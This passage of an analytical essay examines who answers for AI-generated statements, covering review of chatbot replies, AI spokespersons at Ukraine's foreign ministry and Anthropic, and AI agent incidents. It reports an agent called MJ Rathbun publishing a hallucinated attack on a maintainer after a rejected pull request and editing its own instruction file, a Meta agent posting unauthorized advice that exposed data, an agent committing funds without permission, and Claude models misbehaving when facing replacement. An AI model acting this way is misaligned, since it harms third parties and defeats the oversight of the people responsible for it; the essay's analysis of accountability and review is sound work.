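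The court told the two sides to negotiate, and in April 2019 they replaced the general test with a list of topics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk, SEC settle legal fight over his tweets about Tesla* (2019), Musk needed a Tesla lawyer's approval to write about the company's finances, proposed mergers, production and delivery numbers, new lines of business, or forecasts that differed from its official guidance. The list also covered his purchases and sales of Tesla shares, and Tesla or its independent directors could add topics.

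The list was a clear improvement because it covered production numbers, so nobody would have had to debate whether the tweet about 500,000 cars mattered to investors. But the procedure still depended on Musk to submit his tweets for approval. On November 6, 2021, he asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla stock and promised to do what they decided. He had not sought approval for these tweets either, although they concerned a sale of Tesla shares. The SEC sent subpoenas to investigate, and in March 2022 Musk asked the court to block part of the subpoena he had received and to end the agreement.

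### The free speech argument

Musk argued, among other things, that the agreement violated his freedom of speech. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that block speech before it happens, and a duty to get a lawyer's permission to tweet closely resembles one.

Liman rejected the argument in April 2022. People can give up constitutional rights when they settle a lawsuit, and Musk had confirmed in writing that he entered the agreement voluntarily. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. It saw no evidence that the SEC had used the agreement to harass Musk, and pointed out that he could have fought the original charges or negotiated other terms. In April 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

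The courts therefore did not have to decide whether the SEC could have imposed the approval procedure without Musk's consent. A company that restricts its own chatbot does not raise this question, because the First Amendment limits only the government. A law that required human approval for every chatbot reply would be easier to challenge.

### Who decides what needs approval

In 2019 the SEC replaced the flexible standard in Musk's first settlement with a list, while FINRA now wants to replace a fixed rule for brokers with flexible standards. The two changes are more compatible than they seem, because FINRA's proposal would not let brokers decide for themselves, as they write, that a message is too unimportant to submit. Their firm would set its categories in writing in advance, and FINRA could inspect the results. Musk could make that decision himself under the first settlement and, in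 practice, under the second.

A company should not rely only on the language model that writes a reply to decide whether a person needs to see it. A model that has invented a refund rule may also classify the reply as routine. Separate software can sort the drafts into categories that the company has chosen and send doubtful ones to a reviewer.

A chatbot is much easier to control than Musk in one respect. Musk could post from his own Twitter account whenever he liked, and the lawyer who was supposed to approve his tweets worked for the company he ran. A company can route a customer service chatbot's drafts through software that holds certain replies until someone releases them. The chatbot cannot skip this step as long as it has no other way to send messages.

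### What review would cost

Suppose a retailer's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes to check one against the company's policies. Checking them all would take 500 hours a day. The retailer has people check only replies about refunds, prices or which product to buy. If these make up 4% of replies, checking all 400 takes 20 hours a day.

Now suppose 100 of the day's replies are wrong, and 60 of those are among the 400. The number of errors that reviewers stop is

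errors stopped = *E* × *s* × *r*

where *E* is the number of wrong replies, *s* is the share of them that reviewers get to see, and *r* is the share of those that they catch. If reviewers catch 80%, they stop 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 errors. The other 52 go out, 12 of them on the sensitive topics.

Stopping more of the 52 wrong answers that get through would take much more reviewer time per error. Reviewers who read everything with the same accuracy would stop 80 errors instead of 48, but the additional 32 would take 480 hours, or 15 hours each, compared with 25 minutes each for the first 48. Most of the remaining errors would also be less harmful. A customer who hears the wrong closing time may waste a trip, whereas one who relies on a false refund rule can lose as much as Jake Moffatt did.

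The result depends heavily on how well the reviewers catch errors. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught only about a third of them. At that rate, the retailer's reviewers would stop 20 errors and let 80 through in the same 20 hours. Even if they read all 10,000 replies, they would stop only about 33. The retailer would do better to have good reviewers check 400 replies carefully than to have tired ones skim all 10,000.

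The choice of topics to review matters as much. Moffatt's question about bereavement fares would have gone to a reviewer, but Sam's answer about the one-device rule would not, because the customer had asked about logging in. The retailer could also hold any draft that states a company rule or makes a promise, whatever the question was about. If that raised the share held for review from 4% to 10%, review would take 50 hours. The sorting software would have to recognize meaning, since a filter for single words, like the one the German clinic added, would miss a customer who asks for their "money back".

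Customers would also have to wait, perhaps until morning, for the replies that the software holds. The retailer can reduce these delays by approving some wording once and reusing it. FINRA similarly lets firms reuse a template they have already filed, as long as they change little more than the figures. A supervisor could approve a paragraph about late deliveries, and ordinary software could fill in the amount from the customer's order. The chatbot might still choose the wrong paragraph, but it could not make up a new rule.

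For the other 9,600 replies, the retailer can copy FINRA's spot checks. Reading a random 200 a day takes another 10 hours. If 40 of the 9,600 are wrong each day, the sample would contain about 25 errors a month, and reviewers who catch 80% would find about 20. These replies have already gone out, so the retailer has to send a correction to every customer who received the same answer and fix the cause. If several errors concern a subject not on the list, such as warranties, it should add that subject.

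The retailer needs to name people as well as keep records. For each of the 400 replies, the record can show who approved it and when. Nobody approves the other 9,600, but FINRA's rule requires a name even for a retail message that went out without approval. So the retailer could name the manager who runs the chatbot, as long as that manager can change its instructions or switch it off.

A new chatbot should start under stricter rules, as new brokerage firms do. The retailer could limit it to 200 customers a day for the first few weeks and have people check every reply, which would take 10 hours a day. It could then measure how often the chatbot is wrong, and on which topics, instead of guessing at the 4%, the 60 and the 80%.

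## Named AI voices at Ukraine's foreign ministry and Anthropic

Some institutions have given an AI a named public voice of its own, unlike a retailer's chatbot, which is supposed to sound like the retailer. Ukraine's foreign ministry did this in 2024 with Victoria Shi, a computer-generated woman who presented consular news. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did it twice, with a blog called Claude Explains in 2025 and a newsletter by a retired model, Claude Opus 3, in 2026.

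A name suggests a single speaker, but in each case the work was divided differently.

| | Victoria Shi | Claude Explains | Opus 3's newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Ministry staff | Claude, then Anthropic's staff | Claude Opus 3 |
| Who may change it | Ministry staff | Anthropic's staff | Nobody, by Anthropic's own rule |
| Who may stop it | The ministry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
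| Who answers for it | The ministry | Anthropic | Anthropic, although it disclaims endorsement |

### Victoria Shi's script

The ministry presented Shi on May 1, 2024, in a video on its YouTube channel. The first name stands for victory, and the surname abbreviates the Ukrainian for "artificial intelligence." According to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA launches AI to inform on consular issues* (2024), which relays the ministry's announcement, the project team filmed and digitized the singer Rosalie Nombre, who took part without pay. The ministry stressed that Nombre and Shi were different people and that only Shi made official comments for the consular service.

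VOA's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* reports that, according to the ministry's press service, Shi's statements would be "written and verified by real people" and AI helped to generate only the visual part. Shi was therefore less of an AI spokesperson than the headlines implied, and the AI could not make up a rule the way Cursor's chatbot did. A mistake in one of the videos would have been a human mistake, like one in a press release.

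Forgery was a bigger danger, because anyone with similar software could make a figure that looked like Shi say something else. The subject was also sensitive. A week earlier, Ukraine had suspended consular services for men of fighting age living abroad, who would have to go home for their paperwork and might then face the draft. A fake video about an exception to this rule could have done real harm.

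The ministry therefore gave every genuine video a QR code linking to the text of the comment on the ministry's website. It told the public not to trust a video that had no code or linked to any other site. This design is sensible because it makes the website text the official statement and the video only a reading of it.

However, a forger could copy the code from an old video onto a fake one. The code would then lead to a genuine page about something else, and only a viewer who compared the page with the video would notice. Journalists have good reason to check, but someone who receives the clip from a relative probably won't, especially if they are watching it on the phone they would need to scan the code.

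Foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba said that Shi's main purpose was to save diplomats time and resources. But staff still had to write and check every statement, so the ministry saved little more than the time a diplomat would have spent in front of a camera. Shi also could not answer unexpected questions, which is what journalists most need from a spokesperson. The ministry said that Shi did not replace its human spokesperson, a post the ministry was trying to fill at the time.

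In *Ukraine's AI Spokesperson*, Furlong interviewed Shi for the broadcaster RFE/RL and reported the answers as Shi's own. One answer was that Ukraine needs to be "one step ahead technologically" to win the war, almost the same phrase Kuleba had used in the launch announcement. If the ministry followed its rule that people write Shi's statements, the answers came from its press office. The article would have been more useful if it had named the official responsible for them, so that other reporters could call that person.

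The ministry no longer uses Shi. It told the Ukrainian News Agency that it had dropped the project as ineffective (*AI did not work*). In dev.ua's *During the implementation of the project, it did not receive the expected*, the ministry explains that the media showed less interest than it had hoped. That is not very surprising, since journalists could copy quotations from the text on the website.

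### Claude Explains and its byline

Anthropic's blog had the opposite problem, because its readers could not tell how much people had contributed to the posts. The welcome text said that "Claude is writing on every topic under the sun", and the posts had titles such as "Improve code maintainability with Claude". A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic's "subject matter experts and editorial teams" oversaw the blog and enhanced the drafts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI is Writing Its Own Blog*.

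TechCrunch objected that readers could easily think Claude was responsible for all of the text. Futurism also found it unclear how much the AI had written, and quoted a Reddit user who said blogs are not usually in the third person. The spokesperson had described the project as demonstrating how human expertise and AI "can work together", with plans to cover creative writing, data analysis and business strategy.

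Anthropic took the blog down in June 2025, within days of TechCrunch's report. It gave no explanation, though the criticism may have been the reason. More than 24 websites had already linked to the blog's posts, according to Mousicos (2025) in *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude*.

Anthropic had given AI too much credit for the text, whereas critics of AI-written text usually complain that a company has hidden AI's part in it. The arrangement was otherwise careful, because experts worked on the drafts before publication. Under the EU's current labelling rule, a publisher that properly reviews a text and takes editorial responsibility for it would not have to mention AI.

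The byline mattered because Anthropic sells Claude, and programmers would judge the product partly by tutorials published under Claude's name. If a draft contained six coding mistakes and an engineer fixed five, readers would find one and conclude that Claude makes one mistake per tutorial. They might then trust Claude's code at work, where no Anthropic engineer has checked it.

Anthropic could have fixed this by adding one sentence saying that Claude drafted the tutorial and that a named engineer tested the code and rewrote two sections. It could also have published a few drafts next to the finished versions, which would have shown much more clearly how people and AI work together.

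### A newsletter for a retired model

Before retiring Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, Anthropic held "retirement interviews" with it, which are structured conversations meant to find out a model's perspective on its own retirement. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model expressed an interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" that were not replies to people's queries. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed.

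The result was Claude's Corner, a newsletter on Substack. Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* reports that Anthropic planned weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic's staff review each essay and post it by hand. They have promised not to edit them and to set "a high bar for vetoing any content". Anthropic also says that Opus 3 does not speak for the company and that the company does not necessarily endorse what the model writes.

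Anthropic says it takes these measures partly because it is uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake, and considers it worthwhile to act on their preferences when doing so takes few resources. It also sees the measures as a way to reduce safety risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that some Claude models behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, so a less threatening retirement might make such behavior less likely.

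Anthropic acknowledges that retirement interviews are imperfect, because the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. For example, language models tend to go along with what people propose, so Opus 3 might have been just as enthusiastic about a podcast, or about no project at all, as it was about the suggested blog. Anthropic could offer different options in separate conversations and see whether the model keeps choosing the same one. This would show whether the model has a stable preference to respect, though it would not settle whether the model has interests.

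The Decoder is more critical, arguing that official talk of a model's preferences, and now a newsletter, encourages vulnerable people who already believe that chatbots are conscious, and that Anthropic is risking their mental health for publicity. The disclaimer does little about this, since it states only that the essays may not reflect Anthropic's views and doesn't help readers judge how far to believe the model's account of itself.

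Printing the prompt above each essay would help readers interpret it. Anthropic plans to try several approaches, from very minimal prompts to giving the model its past essays, news or company updates. The meaning of an essay about the sadness of retirement depends on whether staff asked for thoughts on retirement or left the topic open.

### Does Opus 3 speak for Anthropic?

Suppose Opus 3 writes an essay arguing that AI systems should be free to refuse any task. Anthropic can publish it without agreeing, and readers should believe the disclaimer as long as the company rarely uses its veto. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic agrees with the essay. If staff publish everything they agree with and 95% of what they disagree with, publication raises that chance to only 51%. If they veto 60% of the essays they disagree with, it rises to 71%.

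When a company vetoes opinions it dislikes, the remaining ones gradually become its own. The high bar for vetoes makes the disclaimer more believable, but readers have to trust that Anthropic keeps to it, because the announcement does not promise to tell them when the company has stopped an essay. A week without an essay would be a clue, but staff could have the model write a replacement. Anthropic could solve this by publishing the number of vetoes and a short reason for each.

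Staff can also influence the newsletter without editing or vetoing anything. A language model writes a different essay each time it is given the same prompt, and the announcement does not say whether staff always post the first one. If 30% of the essays from a prompt criticized Anthropic, staff who generated three would have a 97% chance of getting at least one that didn't, which they could post unedited. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this, but a promise not to edit means more alongside a promise to post the first draft.

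The disclaimer should also protect Anthropic well against promises made in the essays. An essay might say, for example, that every retired Claude model will stay available to the public. Anthropic has kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers but has explicitly not committed to doing the same for every model. A customer who relied on the essay would have trouble showing apparent authority, because Anthropic has said that Opus 3 does not speak for it. The disclaimer needs to appear with every essay, though, because people forward single essays to friends who have never seen the announcement.

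It offers much less protection if an essay falsely accuses a named scientist of inventing data. The scientist would object that Anthropic spread the accusation, and whether Anthropic believed it would matter little. A court in Hamburg held xAI responsible for a Grok post that presumably nobody at the company had read beforehand. At Anthropic, an employee would have read the accusation, decided not to veto it and posted it by hand.

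This could matter even under the American actual malice rule for public figures, because an Anthropic employee reviews the text and that employee's knowledge counts. An employee who believed the accusation would not meet the standard, but one who doubted it and let it through because the bar for vetoes is high might meet it. Review is still worthwhile, since a company that reads nothing will publish more false accusations.

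### The guest columnist

Newspapers also publish opinions they do not share. Editors who run a politician's guest column have selected the text and could have refused it, yet few readers assume that they agree with it. So an organization can host a text it has the power to stop and still decline to endorse it, without contradiction.

But newspapers still have to answer for the decision to publish. In June 2020, the New York Times ran a guest essay by Senator Tom Cotton urging the government to send troops to stop riots. Critics, including many of the paper's own staff, attacked it for printing the essay, though hardly anyone thought the Times shared Cotton's view. The paper first defended the decision, then added a note saying the essay had not met its standards and should not have been published. The opinion editor, James Bennet, who had not read the essay before publication, resigned. Whether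 or not the critics were right, a disclaimer that guest essays do not reflect the paper's views would not have answered their objection.

British editors likewise cannot excuse an inaccurate column by pointing out that a guest wrote it, since the Editors' Code covers outside contributors too.

Opus 3 is a much less independent guest than Senator Cotton was. Anthropic trained the model, chose it for the newsletter partly because users were fond of its character, proposed the format and controls the prompts. Cotton had his own reasons for writing, and he could have taken his essay to another newspaper or complained publicly if the editors changed his argument. Opus 3 can tell the newsletter's readers about a veto only if staff post its complaint. Subscribers can still use the model and publish what it writes for them, which limits how much Anthropic can hide, but they cannot find out which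 essays the company has stopped.

When a human columnist defames someone in a guest column, that person can often sue both the columnist and the newspaper, and the columnist's reputation suffers too. Opus 3 cannot pay damages or lose its career, so Anthropic has to take on the columnist's share of the responsibility as well as the publisher's.

### Reasons to leave the text alone

Anthropic has good reasons not to edit Opus 3's essays the way most newspapers edit guest columns. An unedited essay shows what Opus 3 writes, which is presumably what the newsletter's readers want to know. If staff improved the arguments and removed the odd phrases, the byline would become as misleading as the one on Claude Explains.

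Editing is also easier to abuse than a veto. Anthropic would prefer its retired model to sound content and grateful. An employee who could edit might soften one complaint this week and delete another the next, each time for a plausible reason, and nobody outside the company would notice. With only a veto, the employee would have to reject the whole essay to remove a complaint, which is harder to justify to colleagues.

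And if Opus 3 does have preferences that matter, a text that Anthropic has rewritten would hardly satisfy a wish to share its own reflections. This argument depends on the model's uncertain moral status, but the other two would hold even if Opus 3 had no interests.

The rule works badly when a good essay contains one false sentence. A newspaper editor would ask the columnist to correct it. Anthropic's staff can either veto an essay they otherwise consider worth publishing or knowingly publish the error, and a high bar for vetoes makes them more likely to publish.

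Staff have better options that respect the promise. They could show the model the evidence and ask it to revise the sentence, as an editor would, and tell readers they did so. Or they could leave the essay as it is and put a signed correction above it. A correction would be enough for a wrong date in an essay about the history of computing, but not for the accusation against the scientist, because many readers would remember the accusation and forget the correction. Staff should veto that essay if the model does not remove the accusation.

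The newsletter's subject makes the no-editing rule easier to defend. Anthropic expected philosophical musings, occasional poetry and reflections on AI safety, most of which contain few factual claims that could hurt anybody if wrong. A consular service could not reasonably adopt the same rule. If Ukraine's foreign ministry had let a model write Shi's statements and promised not to correct them, an error about passports could have left someone stranded abroad.

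## An AI agent that published an attack on a programmer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom Ars Technica misquoted. Apparently nobody read the attack first, whereas Anthropic's staff read each of Claude Opus 3's essays before posting it. Shambaugh also had no company to complain to. The agent's deployer came forward anonymously six days later.

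### Two hours in February

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept into the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, he explains that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. Matplotlib therefore required every contribution to involve a person who understood the change.

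Shambaugh's second post describes the task that started the dispute. He had found a way to make some of the code slightly faster and written it up as an exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change would have. MJ Rathbun proposed the change in a pull request on GitHub, the website where Matplotlib's developers work. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for people.

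Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on the agent's website, describes what came next. The agent looked up Shambaugh's contributions and found at least seven accepted speed improvements, including one of 25%. Its own change had cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, and the log calls the difference in treatment hypocrisy. Under "Counterattack", the log lists writing a "scathing" article, publishing it and linking to it under the closed pull request. The first link had the wrong format, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The log doesn't mention a similar check of the article's claims about Shambaugh.

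According to Shambaugh, the agent presented hallucinated details as fact in its article and speculated that he felt threatened and insecure. It also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this". About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its article. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

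After other Matplotlib developers objected, an apology appeared under the agent's name, saying that the agent had "crossed a line". The Register could not establish whether the agent or a person wrote the apology (*AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, 2026). Like Grok's apology on X, it was poor evidence of regret.

### The deployer's account

Shambaugh's fourth post quotes much of the deployer's statement. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on a schedule, keep notes between sessions and use online accounts. The deployer described the project as a kind of social experiment in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the deployer's personal data. The deployer also switched between models from several providers so no single company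 could see everything the agent did.

The deployer told the agent to blog often, because reading the blog was more convenient than getting messages. Their messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, they typically answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reactions, they told it to "act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

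The short replies count heavily against the deployer. The agent was already bringing other people's comments to a person who could have decided how to respond, and the deployer told it to stop.

An OpenClaw agent's character comes from a file called SOUL.md, which works much like a system prompt. MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, with everything else "fair game".

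Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary this file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people often need to get past a model's training and make it misbehave, and it did not mention critics or revenge. But an instruction not to stand down can make a hostile reply more likely when somebody rejects the agent's work, just as xAI's instruction to match a thread's tone made Grok's replies worse in hateful threads.

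The agent could also edit the file. OpenClaw's default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." The deployer did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had been added or changed. A deployer who relies on instructions to control what an agent publishes should at least make the file read-only, or the agent may follow instructions that no person chose.

### How autonomous was the attack?

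Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without anyone ordering or approving it, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

Much of Shambaugh's evidence comes from the agent's activity on GitHub. His third post reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for someone to have written them by hand. The deployer's statement contains spelling mistakes and wanders from point to point, unlike the agent's tidy prose.

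This is good evidence that software wrote the article, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone had asked for it. A message such as "write about this guy" would take five seconds to send and leave no trace on GitHub. The deployer could message the agent throughout the 59 hours and has an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh has seen no logs of the deployer's private messages.

On the other hand, the deployer had little reason to expect so much attention, and the agent did not attack anyone else. I find Shambaugh's odds reasonable, though the first two possibilities are hard to separate. Someone who tells an agent "respond how you want" has agreed in advance to publish an answer they haven't seen, even though they haven't ordered an attack.

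Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the people such agents target. It does matter for prevention, because requiring the deployer's approval could stop an attack nobody intended, whereas a deployer who wanted the attack would approve it.

### An unapproved answer at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted an answer on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer using it, although an employee could have read the answer first. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which summarizes a report by The Information, an employee had asked a technical question on the forum, and the engineer had the agent analyze it.

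The answer was wrong, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorized to see. Futurism's *Panic Stations* attributes the details to company communications and an incident report. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta confirmed the leak to The Guardian (2026), said that nobody had mishandled user data, and stressed that a human could also have given bad advice. The last point is true, and a system that can expose so much data because of one piece of bad advice needs fixing whoever gives it. But the engineer might have spotted the mistake, or at least treated the answer as a draft. The agent's post was labeled as AI-generated, and the employee followed the advice anyway.

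The harm at Meta was potentially much greater than the harm to Shambaugh, but accountability was easier because Meta owned the agent and the forum, employed everyone involved, and could trace what had happened and change the agent's access. Such problems have continued. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported in November that Meta employees had raised concerns about actions its Muse agent took without being asked. They feared the agent might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

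### Being able to post and being permitted to

Meta's agent was able to post on the forum, but nobody had permitted it to post that answer. MJ Rathbun's deployer had given it general permission to blog and reply to people, apparently without ever considering whether this included publishing articles that attacked them.

Yao (2026) describes a more expensive misunderstanding in *Acting with AI*, a law paper on harm done by AI agents. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had allowed the agent to contact people on his behalf, and it was able to promise them money.

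Software usually checks only whether an agent has the access to do something. An access key that lets an agent publish a note about a bug also lets it publish an attack on the person who reported the bug. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent was authorized to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority.

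A deployer can deal with much of this by removing any abilities that go beyond the agent's permission. Meta could let an agent read the forum and send its answer only to the engineer who asked. Matplotlib already lets anyone propose a change but allows only maintainers to add it to the library, so MJ Rathbun's code stayed out. On its own website, which GitHub also hosted, the agent could both write and publish. The deployer could have required a person to accept each article the agent proposed, as Matplotlib does with code.

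### Dividing the fault

Shambaugh calls the article defamatory. He would struggle to win damages for its guesses about his ego, because American law protects opinions, or for its statement that he closed the pull request because it came from an AI, which was true. Invented facts would be a better basis for a claim. If a court found that such facts had harmed him, it could consider whether the deployer, the makers of OpenClaw, the provider of the language model, or GitHub was liable.

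The deployer should bear the largest share of the responsibility. They gave the agent a website, told it to publish often and answer people without asking first, and kept it running after the attack. Reading the article before publication would have taken them about five minutes.

The case against OpenClaw's makers is about design. Yao argues that one request for permission during setup does little once an agent has been acting for days, and that the software should require approval again before a step that could seriously affect someone else. But OpenClaw is open source, so a deployer can remove such a check, and the deployer in this case would probably have been tempted to. Yao thinks that users who knowingly switch off a safeguard may bear more of the fault, but that general permission to send replies does not cover false accusations about a third party. The makers should bear much more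 of the fault if a deployer switches approval on and the software publishes anyway.

It is unclear which company provided the model. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the model as unknown, and the deployer had used several. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article through their websites, but they might not refuse every version of the request, since asking for an article about an unfair rejection looks harmless. A provider that sees only part of an agent's work is also less likely to notice what that work is leading to. Courts may soon say more about what safeguards a provider owes the public. Blycha and colleagues point to a suit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models.

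GitHub wrote none of the article, so it would count as an intermediary. Section 230 would probably protect it in the United States, but in Europe it could become liable after a complaint.

Suppose the court sets damages at $50,000 and assigns 70% to the deployer, 20% to OpenClaw's makers and 10% to the model provider. In some American states, each party pays only its own share, so the victim gets $15,000 if nobody can find the deployer. In others, the victim can collect the full amount from any of the three, so OpenClaw's makers might have to pay $50,000 and then try to recover $35,000 from the unidentified deployer. When the deployer is anonymous, which rule applies can matter more than the exact percentages.

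### Contractors, employees and agents

Yao proposes dividing fault by looking at the particular step that caused the harm. A court would use the agent's logs to ask

1. whether a person had set an overall goal,
2. whether a chain of logged steps connects that goal to the harmful step,
3. whether the step was within the agent's declared scope and permissions, and
4. whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without confirmation.

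If the harmful step was an unauthorized way of pursuing the person's goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. People who let a contractor choose the methods are generally not liable for those methods. If the agent replaced the person's goal with one of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", such as a delivery driver who abandons the route to visit a friend. The employer is not liable for harm the driver causes on that trip, and Yao would hold the AI system's developer liable instead.

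Yao uses the attack on Shambaugh as one of four test cases, and thinks the agent moved towards a frolic when it generated the attack. The log could be read either way. The deployer wanted the agent to submit code, and shaming a maintainer is an ugly but familiar way to get code accepted. But the log also includes building a case for "AI contributor rights", which the deployer does not seem to have asked for.

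According to Yao, a deployer's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the system and whether they ignored warning signs, and a developer or deployer might be primarily liable if the system could publish harmful claims without meaningful review.

I think the comparisons with contractors and employees still favor the deployer too much. A victim who cannot sue the person who hired a contractor can usually sue the contractor, who has money, insurance or at least a reputation to protect, but MJ Rathbun has none of these. Moving the liability to the developer helps if the developer is a large company, but less if it is a free software project. The comparisons also give deployers a reason to supervise less, because the less they tell an agent, the more easily they can say it acted on its own.

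The older view that software is an instrument of the person who uses it avoids this problem. Under that view, the deployer is responsible first and can then try to recover money from the developer if the product was defective.

Yao's emphasis on logs is useful under either approach. Developers and deployers who control the records would have to preserve the agent's instructions, actions and approvals, and a court could hold missing records against them. In this case, a complete log would probably show whether the deployer had asked for the attack.

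### Laws against blaming the AI

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, an early law of its kind, has been in force since May 2024. It bars a company accused of violating the state's consumer protection laws from arguing in its defense that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. If Utah pursued a company like Anysphere over a rule that its support chatbot had invented, the company could not use that defense.

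The act would not have helped Shambaugh, because the deployer was not selling him anything. It also allows a court to convict someone who commits a crime with the help of generative AI or intentionally causes the AI to commit one. That leaves open what happens to a deployer who was careless but intended no crime.

California's AB 316 is broader because it is not limited to consumer protection. It took effect on January 1, 2026, about six weeks before the attack, so the deployer of MJ Rathbun could not defeat a suit there just by saying the agent had acted autonomously. But the law creates no new claim, so Shambaugh would still have to prove defamation, including fault. Yao points out that the law also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

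AB 316 still allows the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Blycha and colleagues answer that the legal test is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. They add that deployers should already know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, because so many incidents have been published.

MJ Rathbun's deployer has a better excuse than later deployers will have. Shambaugh called the attack the first of its kind, and OpenClaw had been spreading for only a few weeks. Someone who gives an agent a blog and the same instructions today could easily have read about this case.

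### Finding the deployer

These laws are little use to a victim who does not know whom to sue. The Register wrote to the Gmail address linked to the agent's GitHub account and got no reply. GitHub told The Register that people may set up a "machine account" with a valid email address if they accept responsibility for what it does, but did not say whether account holders must answer complaints.

The agent's own comments didn't identify its deployer either. In one comment on GitHub, it wrote that its deployer had given it new guidance, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This would show that the person controls the account, but not who they are. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the host to hand over its records.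 That takes time and money, and the records may contain only another anonymous email address.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that connects each AI agent to an identified person or organization, and want organizations to admit only registered agents. This would work best for agents that companies use to deal with each other. It would be less effective against someone running a model on a home computer, because that person could give the agent an ordinary account and let it pass for a person.

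A public register of names would also have drawbacks. People have good reasons to publish anonymously, and Shambaugh withheld clues about the deployer's location because he did not want to start a witch hunt. GitHub could instead verify who runs each machine account, keep the name private unless a court orders its release, and display an address where that person must answer complaints. If the person does not answer a serious complaint within two days, GitHub could suspend the account. Some deployers would lie about using an agent, but those who merely forget to supervise one would often be reachable.

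### What an editor would do

Editorial control of an agent like MJ Rathbun would start with a person who takes responsibility for its website. Shambaugh noted that when Ars Technica retracted its article about the attack, readers at least knew whom to be unhappy with. A name on the agent's website would likewise tell readers who is responsible, though a pseudonym with a working address would be enough for most complaints.

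That person should read anything about a real person before the agent publishes it. A simple program could hold every draft containing a name or GitHub username from discussions the agent had joined. It would have caught the attack on Shambaugh, which had his name in its title. But the agent could also attack "the maintainer who closed my pull request" without naming anyone, so holding all articles would be safer.

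Comments are harder to screen because programmers mention each other constantly, often just to say thanks. The program could let short technical replies through and hold any comment that links to the agent's own website, as the one to Shambaugh did. A hostile comment without a link would still get through, but other people could answer it in the same discussion.

Complaints also have to reach a human. Matplotlib's developers replied to the agent, and Shambaugh wrote it a long, patient explanation of why the article was inappropriate. The agent could generate an apology, but only the deployer could decide whether to keep running it. When the deployer heard about the complaints, they should have paused the agent and read the article, which would have taken less time than the maintainers spent writing to the agent.

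Finally, someone has to retract what was wrong. The Register found that the article had disappeared, but did not know whether the agent, the deployer or GitHub had removed it. Shambaugh, however, later said that it had stayed up after the apology, and took this as a sign that the deployer was absent. Either way, GitHub's record of changes still contained the text. Quietly deleting an article also does not correct the beliefs of readers who already accepted it. The deployer could have replaced the article with a correction at the same address, listing the false claims, and linked to it under the pull request.

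Shambaugh asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and it is no longer active on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to keep the account's public record, which lets others check what happened.

### Would approval make the agent useless?

People use agents because they don't want to approve every step. Shambaugh's third post quotes Dania Durnas of the security company Aikido, who wrote of OpenClaw, "It's only useful when it's dangerous." Approving each file the agent opened and each test it ran could have taken the deployer as much work as fixing the bugs without it.

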